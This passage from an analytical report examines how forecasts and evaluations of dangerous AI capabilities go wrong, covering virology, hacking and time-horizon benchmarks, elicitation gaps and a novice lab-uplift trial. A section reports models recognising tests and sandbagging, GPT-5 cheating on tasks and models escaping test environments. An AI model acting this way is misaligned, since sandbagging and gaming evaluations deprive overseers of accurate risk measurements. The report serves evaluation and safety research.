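slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to prove a lack of skill. If the probabilities had been right and the events independent, all three would have happened 12% of the time, which is unlikely but not extraordinary.

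Most of the penalty comes from the 30% forecast. A model would reach the "high" level for these weapons if it could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, meaningful help in creating a known one. Many respondents argued that models would not come up with truly novel threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also doubted that models would give non-experts much help, and Epoch AI thinks they were wrong about that, pointing to OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

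Strictly speaking, these were forecasts of OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI chose the levels, ran the tests and announced the results, and it could raise a rating as a precaution before it was sure a model had the capability. It could also change the categories, as it did with persuasion in April 2025. Developers who forecast their own tiers under the Code will face the same difficulty if they change the tiers before the forecast date.

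### The Virology Capabilities Test

The largest known forecasting error about a dangerous capability concerns laboratory virology. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model or person can troubleshoot virology experiments. A question might describe a culture in which the virus failed to grow and ask which step to change. This practical knowledge is hard to learn from textbooks, so developers treat the lack of it as a possible barrier for someone trying to make a virus. However, the test is written and doesn't require anyone to carry out the procedure.

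*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on when AI would match a top team of virologists on the test. The best of five teams that took the test set the benchmark. The median respondent expected AI to match it only after 2030. Working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the researchers then found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025. Under the sign convention for dates, the error is at least +5 years.

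Part of this error came from not knowing what models could already do. The capability appeared within months of the survey, and many participants may not have known how well the models of the day performed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* itself describes the experts as underestimating current capabilities. A developer can avoid much of this error by testing its latest model before forecasting.

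Respondents had also associated the event with a higher risk of a human-caused epidemic, so its early arrival mattered for their own estimates of harm. But the test covers only one of several capabilities in the study. Most experts expected models to reach those capabilities between 2030 and 2040, and the researchers thought models had probably already reached another, giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

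### METR's time-horizon trend

A trend over several years gives forecasters more information than a single test, especially one on which models quickly reach the top score. The best-known example is the trend in METR's time horizon.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe how METR measures it. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, which took people between about a second and 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and had each model attempt them about eight times. For each model they then fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

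p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%.

Plotted against release dates, horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, or roughly every seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of about one hour. If the trend had continued, the horizon 20 months later would have been

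1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, a forecast error of +1.9 doublings. Several earlier measurements show when the gap opened. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), the one for Claude Opus 4.6 is in Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the one for Claude Mythos Preview is in Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

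| Date | Model | Seven-month trend | METR's measurement | Signed error (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 hours | 4.8 hours | +1.1 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.0 hours | about 12 hours | +2.0 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 4.0 hours | about 16 hours | +2.0 |
| November 2026 | Best public model | 7.2 hours | up to 27 hours | +1.9 |

The individual figures are rough. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR described measurements at the level of Claude Mythos Preview as noisy. But the error is positive on all four dates, and even the lower end of the Claude Opus 4.6 interval is above the trend.

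The size of the error also depends on which model the forecast starts from. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, well above the long-run trend. A forecast that starts from o3 with the same doubling time gives about 13 hours for November 2026, which reduces the error to about one doubling.

Kwa and colleagues had noticed that progress might be speeding up. Using only models from 2024, they calculated a doubling time of 143 days. Starting from one hour in March 2025, that rate would have given about 19 hours by November 2026, an error of only half a doubling. They had little confidence in the faster trend because it was based on few models. The long-run trend used more data, but much of it predated a change in how companies trained models. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI dates a clear acceleration on several measures to 2024, when reasoning models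 arrived. These models work through a problem in many steps before they answer.

The ends of the confidence interval, doubling times of 166 and 240 days, give horizons of about 13 and 6 hours for November 2026, both far below 27 hours. Kwa and colleagues made clear that the interval covers only uncertainty about the past trend. They regarded future changes in the trend, and differences between test tasks and real work, as the main sources of uncertainty. A developer that used the published interval as its safety margin would have left out the largest source of error.

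Some of the gap may come from changes in how METR measures capabilities. Its November figure uses new, harder tasks, and Costa found that one doubling under the original version of METR's measure corresponded to about 1.2 doublings under the next version. Adjusting the seven-month forecast for that change alone raises it to about 11 hours and lowers the error to +1.3 doublings. Nobody has published a similar conversion for the newest tasks.

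*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests that the growth rate of time horizons is better established than their level. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a few attempts or a guess. When ErnestScribbler allowed for this, doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A shift that is the same for all models would not affect a forecast of when horizons will grow from one measured level to another, but it would affect a forecast of when they will reach a risk tier that a company has set at a fixed length, such as 40 hours.

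### Test tasks and real work

Naam disputes that these horizons describe what models can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, he argues that METR's tasks favour AI because a computer can mark the results, and that real research is much messier. His evidence includes data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

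A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a horizon of roughly three hours or a little less, which is about a ninth of METR's highest figure and less than half the seven hours forecast. This gap does not show that growth was slower than forecast, because the forecast started from one hour on METR's tasks and OpenAI has not given a comparable starting point for real work in March 2025. If the horizon on real work was only 20 minutes then, it would have grown faster than the seven-month trend.

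Naam's argument therefore casts more doubt on using METR's hours to describe real work than on the finding that progress sped up. OpenAI's own figures roughly doubled in seven months, but they varied a lot by type of work, from 79% success at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing code for running models. For a risk assessment, the success rate on the work most similar to the dangerous task matters more than the average.

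### AI 2027 and forecasts for 2026

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI could take over AI research and then improve very quickly. An independent tracker compares 53 of its predictions with events. In spring 2026, it listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track and four as behind. The other 22 were only beginning to show or could not yet be tested.

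Several general milestones and expansions of computing power came later than AI 2027 predicted. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. In February 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

Dangerous cyber capabilities, by contrast, arrived earlier than forecast. The scenario had an AI with advanced hacking abilities appearing in early 2027. About a year before that date, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities on its own, an ability that emerged from general training in programming and reasoning. The tracker's maintainer concludes that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. The scorecard is weak evidence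 for that conclusion, with only three predictions ahead of schedule and four behind, but the vulnerability finding is consistent with the forecasting error on Cybench.

The general milestones may not keep arriving late. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November after an 11-week investigation, concluded that capabilities at the company were advancing roughly twice as fast as before (with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, and notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Outsiders can't check much of the finding, because Anthropic removed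 most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

Kokotajlo has revised his forecasts in both directions as the evidence changed. After the scenario appeared, he moved his median date for an AI that fully automates programming to late 2029, and then, in early 2026, to mid-2028. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), he wrote in November that it looked as if an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would come in 2027 after all. A developer that treated each date as settled would have postponed its safeguards and then had to hurry.

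Most other forecasts for 2026 have so far turned out too low. In April, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to forecast the longest task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. METR's record was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the growth that the experts expected over eight months therefore happened in less than three weeks.

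The same panel made a clearer error in an earlier survey. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. After new results from models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* called this a substantial underestimate.

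In January 2026, Cotra chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier one by the end of the year and a 20% chance of managing the harder one. She scored these forecasts in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Progress in mathematics was far ahead of her forecasts, with several AI systems getting perfect marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July. Games were slightly ahead, while video and practical organisation were roughly on track, though no AI had planned a wedding. Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

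She had also forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March she thought this was clearly too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is only 0.2 doublings higher. With a month of the year left, her original forecast looks more accurate than she thought in March, although METR's change of tasks makes the comparison uncertain. AI Digest's survey for 2026, which closed in January, will allow a broader check after the year ends.

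### Direction and spread of the errors

Most errors in this record are positive, meaning models were more capable, or arrived earlier, than forecasters expected. The 2021 contest and the 2025 survey include six percentage forecasts with a calculated error, and five of them were too low. The six errors average +0.58 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of about 0.85. If the next error came from the same distribution, a forecast of 50% would most likely be followed by a score of about 64%, with a one-standard-deviation range of 43% to 81%.

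That average depends heavily on MATH, without which it falls to +0.31. The forecasters of 2025 had also seen the earlier surprises and raised their expectations, so errors from 2021 may exaggerate how far off current forecasts are. But people who knew this history published the seven-month trend in 2025, and it was still almost two doublings too low.

Judging forecasts of dates takes more caution than judging forecasts of scores, because errors are known sooner when a capability arrives early. Suppose that two forecasters name 2031 for two different capabilities, and that one arrives in 2025 and the other in 2037. At the end of 2026, only the first forecaster's error of +6 years is known. The second forecaster's error of −6 years won't be known until 2037. The virology forecast was wrong by at least five years, but the experts' other forecasts from the same study may still turn out too early.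 A fair average error can be calculated only after those forecasts resolve, or from questions that all resolve on the same day, as AI Digest's did.

Those questions give some support to the idea that forecasters miss dangerous capabilities by more than general ones. The errors on the three general tests with percentage scores were −0.55, +0.03 and +0.57, which average +0.02. The error on the hacking test was +1.03, and all three of OpenAI's scorable risk levels rose. Claude Mythos Preview's early discovery of software vulnerabilities and the virology result also give the idea some support.

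Forecasters have clearly underestimated dangerous capabilities several times, but a handful of related cases can't establish that they underestimate them more than other fast-moving abilities. Some of the largest errors were in ordinary mathematics, which poses no danger. The MATH forecast missed by almost twice as much as the Cybench forecast, and superforecasters gave the Olympiad gold medal a probability of 2.3%. The evidence on danger also comes from only two areas, cyber and biology. There is no outcome for persuasion, and only one change of rating for autonomy.

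## Errors in measuring what a model can do

Anyone who checks a forecast against a test score assumes that the score is right. Developers assume the same when they use a score to decide which risk tier a model has reached. Scores can be too high, but they are more often too low.

### Why a score is usually a lower bound

A model that breaks into a test computer clearly has the ability to do so, but one that fails may also have the ability and have run out of time, lacked a tool or refused the request. Testers who remove these obstacles get a higher score from the same model, so a score is usually a lower bound on what the model can do. The worst behaviour testers observe is usually a lower bound too, because users may later find something worse. Most evaluations are therefore more likely to understate the worst-case risk than to exaggerate it.

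This reasoning fails if a success doesn't reflect real ability. A model may have seen the answers during training, found a way to cheat, or succeeded by luck once in many attempts. The score then overstates how well the model would do on a new task.

### Measuring the elicitation error

The elicitation error is the part of a score's shortfall that comes from testers not getting the model's best performance. To measure it, testers can give the same model the same questions again, with better tools or more computing time:

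elicitation error = log-odds(best later score) − log-odds(score at release)

The result is a minimum, because someone may still find a better method.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a basic scaffold, which is software that connects a model to tools and organises its work. The model fixed about 33% of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified. With the best public scaffold, the same model fixed 62.2%. The elicitation error is

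0.50 − (−0.71) = +1.21,

which is larger than the forecasting error of +1.03 on Cybench. Some of the gain came from tailoring the scaffold to the test, for instance with separate prompts for locating a fault and for checking the repair. But an attacker could tailor a scaffold to a particular kind of attack in the same way.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested the same models on the same questions with different scaffolds. GAIA tests the work of a general assistant, such as finding and combining information. On its harder questions, Anthropic's Opus model scored 56% with the worst scaffold and 84% with the best, a difference of 1.42 in log-odds. A tester who picked an average scaffold would have underestimated the model by less. The cheapest combination in the study, a Gemini model with one of the scaffolds, was also the most accurate on the harder questions.

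The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 frontier systems, found a smaller gain when it improved a scaffold already in use. Two weeks of work on the scaffold's instructions, tools and structure raised a leading model's score on hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI's best scaffold also needed only about 13% as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate. That would cut an attacker's computing cost for the same performance by a factor of almost eight.

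Elicitation can matter more than the choice of model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that METR found this for some tasks in 2024. In AISI's data on SWE-bench, new models with a basic scaffold historically scored below the previous generation with the best scaffold. A developer that tested a new model with a basic scaffold could have concluded that it was less capable than models already in use. The gap had narrowed by 2025, though AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the test was running out of hard tasks. The GAIA study found no sign that stronger models were less sensitive to the scaffold, and among Anthropic's models the sensitivity grew on the harder questions.

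These comparisons show how large elicitation errors can get, but not how large they were in developers' own release tests, which may have used better scaffolds. To find that out, a developer would have to keep the exact model and set-up from its release test and repeat the test later. Otherwise, improvements in the model could be mistaken for elicitation error. After its first tests of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version, which in three of ten attempts completed a simulated network attack that no model had completed before (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). At least part of that gain came from the change in the model.

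It is also unclear when testers have done enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes that testers match the effort a motivated attacker would make. But it acknowledges that they can always improve a model's performance further, and it leaves open how much effort is appropriate. It also warns that someone may discover a new technique after release that shows the safeguards were too weak all along.

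### Small computing budgets

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task, to save money and keep results comparable. A model that hits the limit counts as having failed, even if it was close to a solution.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared models' success at the largest token budget in common use with their success at a still larger one. It tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without. Within an attempt, it could keep revising and resubmitting its answer.

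| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 |
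| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 |

The gains on the two programming tests are small partly because the budgets there less than doubled. On HealthBench the budget grew more than 600-fold and the score barely moved, which is much better evidence that extra computing doesn't always help. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the study used only 12 of its problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means only one or two more problems solved on average.

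Hacking tests are among the tests where the token budget affects results most. McFadyen and colleagues also tested ten models on 71 hacking challenges, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI and the security company Irregular found that models released since November 2025 can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual (AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*). Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

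In these tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. The elicitation error would be +2.10 in log-odds, enough to move a model into a higher risk tier.

Cost is a weak excuse for such an error. An attempt with up to 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, running the 71 hacking challenges five times each would cost around $3,550 per model. Longer and harder tests cost more. An individual attacker could also afford many attempts at $10 each.

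The effect on a time horizon can be just as large. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study by the research firm Lyptus, in which the best models had a horizon of about three hours on hacking tasks with a budget of 2 million tokens. According to a summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the researchers then gave GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, and its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the study's recent rate of one doubling every 5.7 months.

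Some of that increase may be luck. The model retried only the tasks it had failed, so a second try could raise its score but not lower it. A model with a 50% chance of passing each task would go from 50% to 75% without any increase in the budget. A fairer comparison would repeat all the tasks.

Budgets also distort comparisons between models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks more reliably. With a small budget, a new model might look no more capable than its predecessor, while attackers with more computing power would find a clear difference. This is a problem for a common shortcut described in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Under this shortcut, a developer can infer that a new model is safe if it scores no higher than an older one that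 the developer considered safe.

AISI cautions that its results may not apply outside hacking, and that METR's work suggests some software tasks don't benefit in the same way from more tokens. A developer can check its own tests by plotting success against tokens used. If success is still rising at the token limit, the score understates what the model can do.

### Tests that are too easy

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can't measure further gains. Models now score above 90% on MMLU, for example, which is why researchers created Humanity's Last Exam (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026)). More elicitation doesn't solve this problem, because the test has no harder questions.

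In May 2026, AISI's hacking tasks proved too short to measure the time horizons of two models. The longest task takes an expert an estimated 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens. Testers can estimate a time horizon only if some tasks are long enough that the model fails fairly often. If it never fails at 12 hours, the results can't distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200.

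AISI kept the token limit because success rates without it were too high to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time, but it does so by understating what they can do. The resulting figures are useful for tracking growth but would be a poor basis for deciding that a model is below a risk tier.

Even this restricted measure showed rapid growth. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Over 14 months, task length would double 1.75 times at the first rate and about 3 times at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a lasting acceleration.

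In AISI's tests, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023, and by October 2025 the best completed about half. AISI believes it may still be underestimating the most that models can do, because it often can't train them further for a task, doesn't use as much computing time as possible and doesn't always build a special scaffold. If these restrictions hold back newer models more than older ones, capabilities have grown faster than AISI measured.

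Replacing old tasks helps, but it can also change the estimated rate of progress. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* makes this point about the revision of METR's time-horizon test.

Comparisons with people can become uninformative before a test is saturated. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the model Beam a score of 52% on the text-only questions in the second version of the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.1% for human experts. Models could still score higher, but knowing that a model beats the experts no longer helps to tell the leading models apart. The test's makers also noticed that models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers to a few questions. If the models are right, the test marks some correct answers as wrong.

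### Models that recognise a test

The 2026 International AI Safety Report warns that some models can now distinguish tests from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. Such a model might deliberately do badly in a capability evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging, or act more carefully than usual in a test of its behaviour. Either would make the model look less dangerous than it is.

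There is less evidence that this has lowered capability scores. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for models that wrote in their reasoning that they intended to underperform. It found none, although in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently. But models can underperform when told to. AISI's detection methods also became less accurate on complex tasks, where a deliberate failure is hard to tell from an honest mistake. A model might also underperform without writing down its intention.

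Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR used an AI system to review the model's reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). OpenAI also answered a list of questions about how it had developed the model, which increased METR's confidence in the results. Outsiders who see only the scores can't make these checks.

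These findings date from 2025 and may not apply to current models. In November 2026, the commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, listed sandbagging among the problems that users of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra need to worry about. This passing remark is not a measurement, but it is a reason to repeat the checks on each new model.

### A capability that went unnoticed for 14 months

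Errors of this kind matter more the longer they go unnoticed. The time between a capability coming into existence and an assessor finding it is the detection lag, and the clearest case comes from the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio had virologists answer questions in their own areas of expertise, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and outperformed 94% of the virologists on matching questions. But SecureBio also tested older models, and found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already beaten the median expert (SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*). The detection lag is therefore

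April 2025 − February 2024 = 14 months.

The true lag could be somewhat longer, since Google had the model before releasing it. It could also be shorter, because SecureBio does not say which version of Gemini 1.5 Pro it tested, and a later version may have been better than the first.

The delay happened mainly because nobody had a suitable test in early 2024. SecureBio had to recruit virologists, collect more than 500 questions from them, have other experts review each one, and remove those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Models kept improving during this work. By the time SecureBio could show that a model had outscored the median expert, the best model had outscored almost all the experts.

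A doubling time can be used to convert a lag in months into a gap in capability. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows fourfold in 14 months. AISI calculated a faster rate from METR's data since late 2024, one doubling every 4.2 months, which gives tenfold growth over the same period. These figures describe software tasks, so they are only a rough guide to how far virology skills might advance unnoticed.

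When models first outperformed experts also depends on the test. On AISI's written questions about laboratory problems, a model first did so in mid-2024, a few months later than in SecureBio's results. On AISI's questions with images, no model did so until mid-2025. The experts there scored between 42% and 64%, so models had to score much higher to beat them than in SecureBio's test.

### Scores that are too high

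Leaked questions have the opposite effect to weak elicitation. If test questions and answers appear in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may remember an answer that it could not have worked out. Suppose a model can solve 30% of new questions, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. Its score will be

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 30% = 44%.

The signed error is −0.61 in log-odds, about half the size of the elicitation error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in the opposite direction.

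Developers can search training data for test questions and remove them, but they may miss reworded copies. Test creators can also keep some questions private. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions and others held back for this purpose. If a model scores 44% on the public questions and 30% on equally difficult private ones, the 14-point gap is an estimate of how much the public score is inflated. Without such a comparison, readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memory.

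Cheating also inflates scores. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it detected many cases of the model cheating on tasks. A marking program that checks only the final result could count these as successes. The ability to cheat may be worrying in itself, but the test was meant to measure a different ability.

Generous scoring can have a similar effect. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of the model's answers was correct. In attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most tests when they counted only the first or last answer. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A patient could not tell which answer to trust, whereas a hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked.

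High scores can conceal unreliability. Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions of a question.

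This result probably exaggerates how often models fail at ordinary easy tasks, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one leading model had already got wrong. Mistakes in interpreting images made up 73% of the wrong answers, so the result is weak evidence of how reliably models write code or give advice on laboratory work. But it contradicts the idea that a score is always a lower bound, because a model may get a question right once and still be unreliable at that kind of question.

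How much this unreliability reduces the danger depends on whether an attacker can try again. If a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts to break into a computer and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

If a task has 20 steps that must all go right, a model that is 97% reliable at each step completes the whole task only

0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%

of the time. For attacks that are cheap to repeat, a developer should therefore look at the best result in many attempts. For a long laboratory procedure in which one mistake can ruin weeks of work, consistency matters more.

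## Errors in predicting harm from test scores

Even an accurate score only shows how well a model does on a test. To estimate harm, a developer has to judge how much the model's answers would help someone trying to cause it. This judgement has mattered most in biology. Anthropic reports that within a year its Claude models went from below world-class experts to comfortably above them on the Virology Capabilities Test. Results like this influenced OpenAI, Anthropic and Google when they decided to add safeguards, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

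### From a correct answer to an attack

To cause harm, someone with a correct answer still needs practical skill, materials, time and intent. A model can explain a procedure and help find mistakes faster, but it can't do the physical lab work or supply a laboratory.

Suppose a person needs the right plan, the skill to carry it out, and the materials, and has a 20%, 10% and 50% chance of getting each. If the chances are independent, the person succeeds with a probability of

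0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1%.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person has a 20% chance of finding a right plan and a 5% chance of carrying out a right plan in the laboratory. Their total chance of success is 1%. A model that raises the chance of a right plan to 80% raises the total to 4%, so an improvement of 60 percentage points on a written test becomes 3 points in the laboratory. If the person could have found a good plan online 70% of the time anyway, the model raises the total only from 3.5% to 4%. A developer therefore can't infer uplift from a test score. To estimate expected harm from uplift, the developer also needs to know how many people would try.

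Experts disagree most about practical skill, often called "tacit knowledge" because people learn it by doing and find it hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) sort these skills by how long they take to learn. Pipetting and sterile work take days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so inexperience is weak protection against it.

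Hacking is different because a model can carry out the whole attack. The models that escaped their test environments in 2026 attacked real systems without a person performing the steps. Evidence about novices in a laboratory is therefore little help in predicting the harm from a model with a high hacking score.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest study of whether AI models' scores on biology tests translate into laboratory success. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes how Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block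 dangerous requests.

In the study reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

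Three of the five tasks were "core" tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three.

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
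| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The difference on the main outcome is −1.4 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 3.8 points,

so the rough 95% interval is −1.4 ± 1.96 × 3.8, or about −9 to +6 points. This approximation is not very reliable with only nine successes. Newcombe's method, which suits small counts better, gives −10 to +7.

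The 95% interval excludes an effect as large as the one Hong and colleagues assumed when they chose the size of the trial, which was an increase of 21.6 points in the success rate, from 18.8% to 40.4%. But the interval does not exclude an increase from 6.6% to 12%, which would nearly double the number of novices who succeed. As a ratio, it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. A doubling would matter for a risk that depends on a few people succeeding, but with such low success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 320 people in each group.

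Other results suggest the models helped somewhat. The group with models finished cell culture about six days earlier, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

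The trial may overstate or understate how much models would help an attacker. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, whereas an attacker would have to obtain everything and connect the steps. But an attacker might take longer than eight weeks or use the models more skilfully. Four in ten participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model to diagnose it. More practice with the models might not help, however, because participants who used them more were not noticeably more successful at cell culture.

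### Forecasts of the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came in. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last two columns show the values that the log-odds formula gives for these medians.

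| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and models | Signed error, internet only | Signed error, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | −1.8 | −2.5 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| Outcome | 6.6% | 5.2% | – | – |

Biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Every error is negative, meaning that forecasters expected more novices to succeed than actually did. The full sample's error of −1.9 is about the same size as the +1.94 error in the 2021 contest, whose forecasts underestimated scores on the MATH test.

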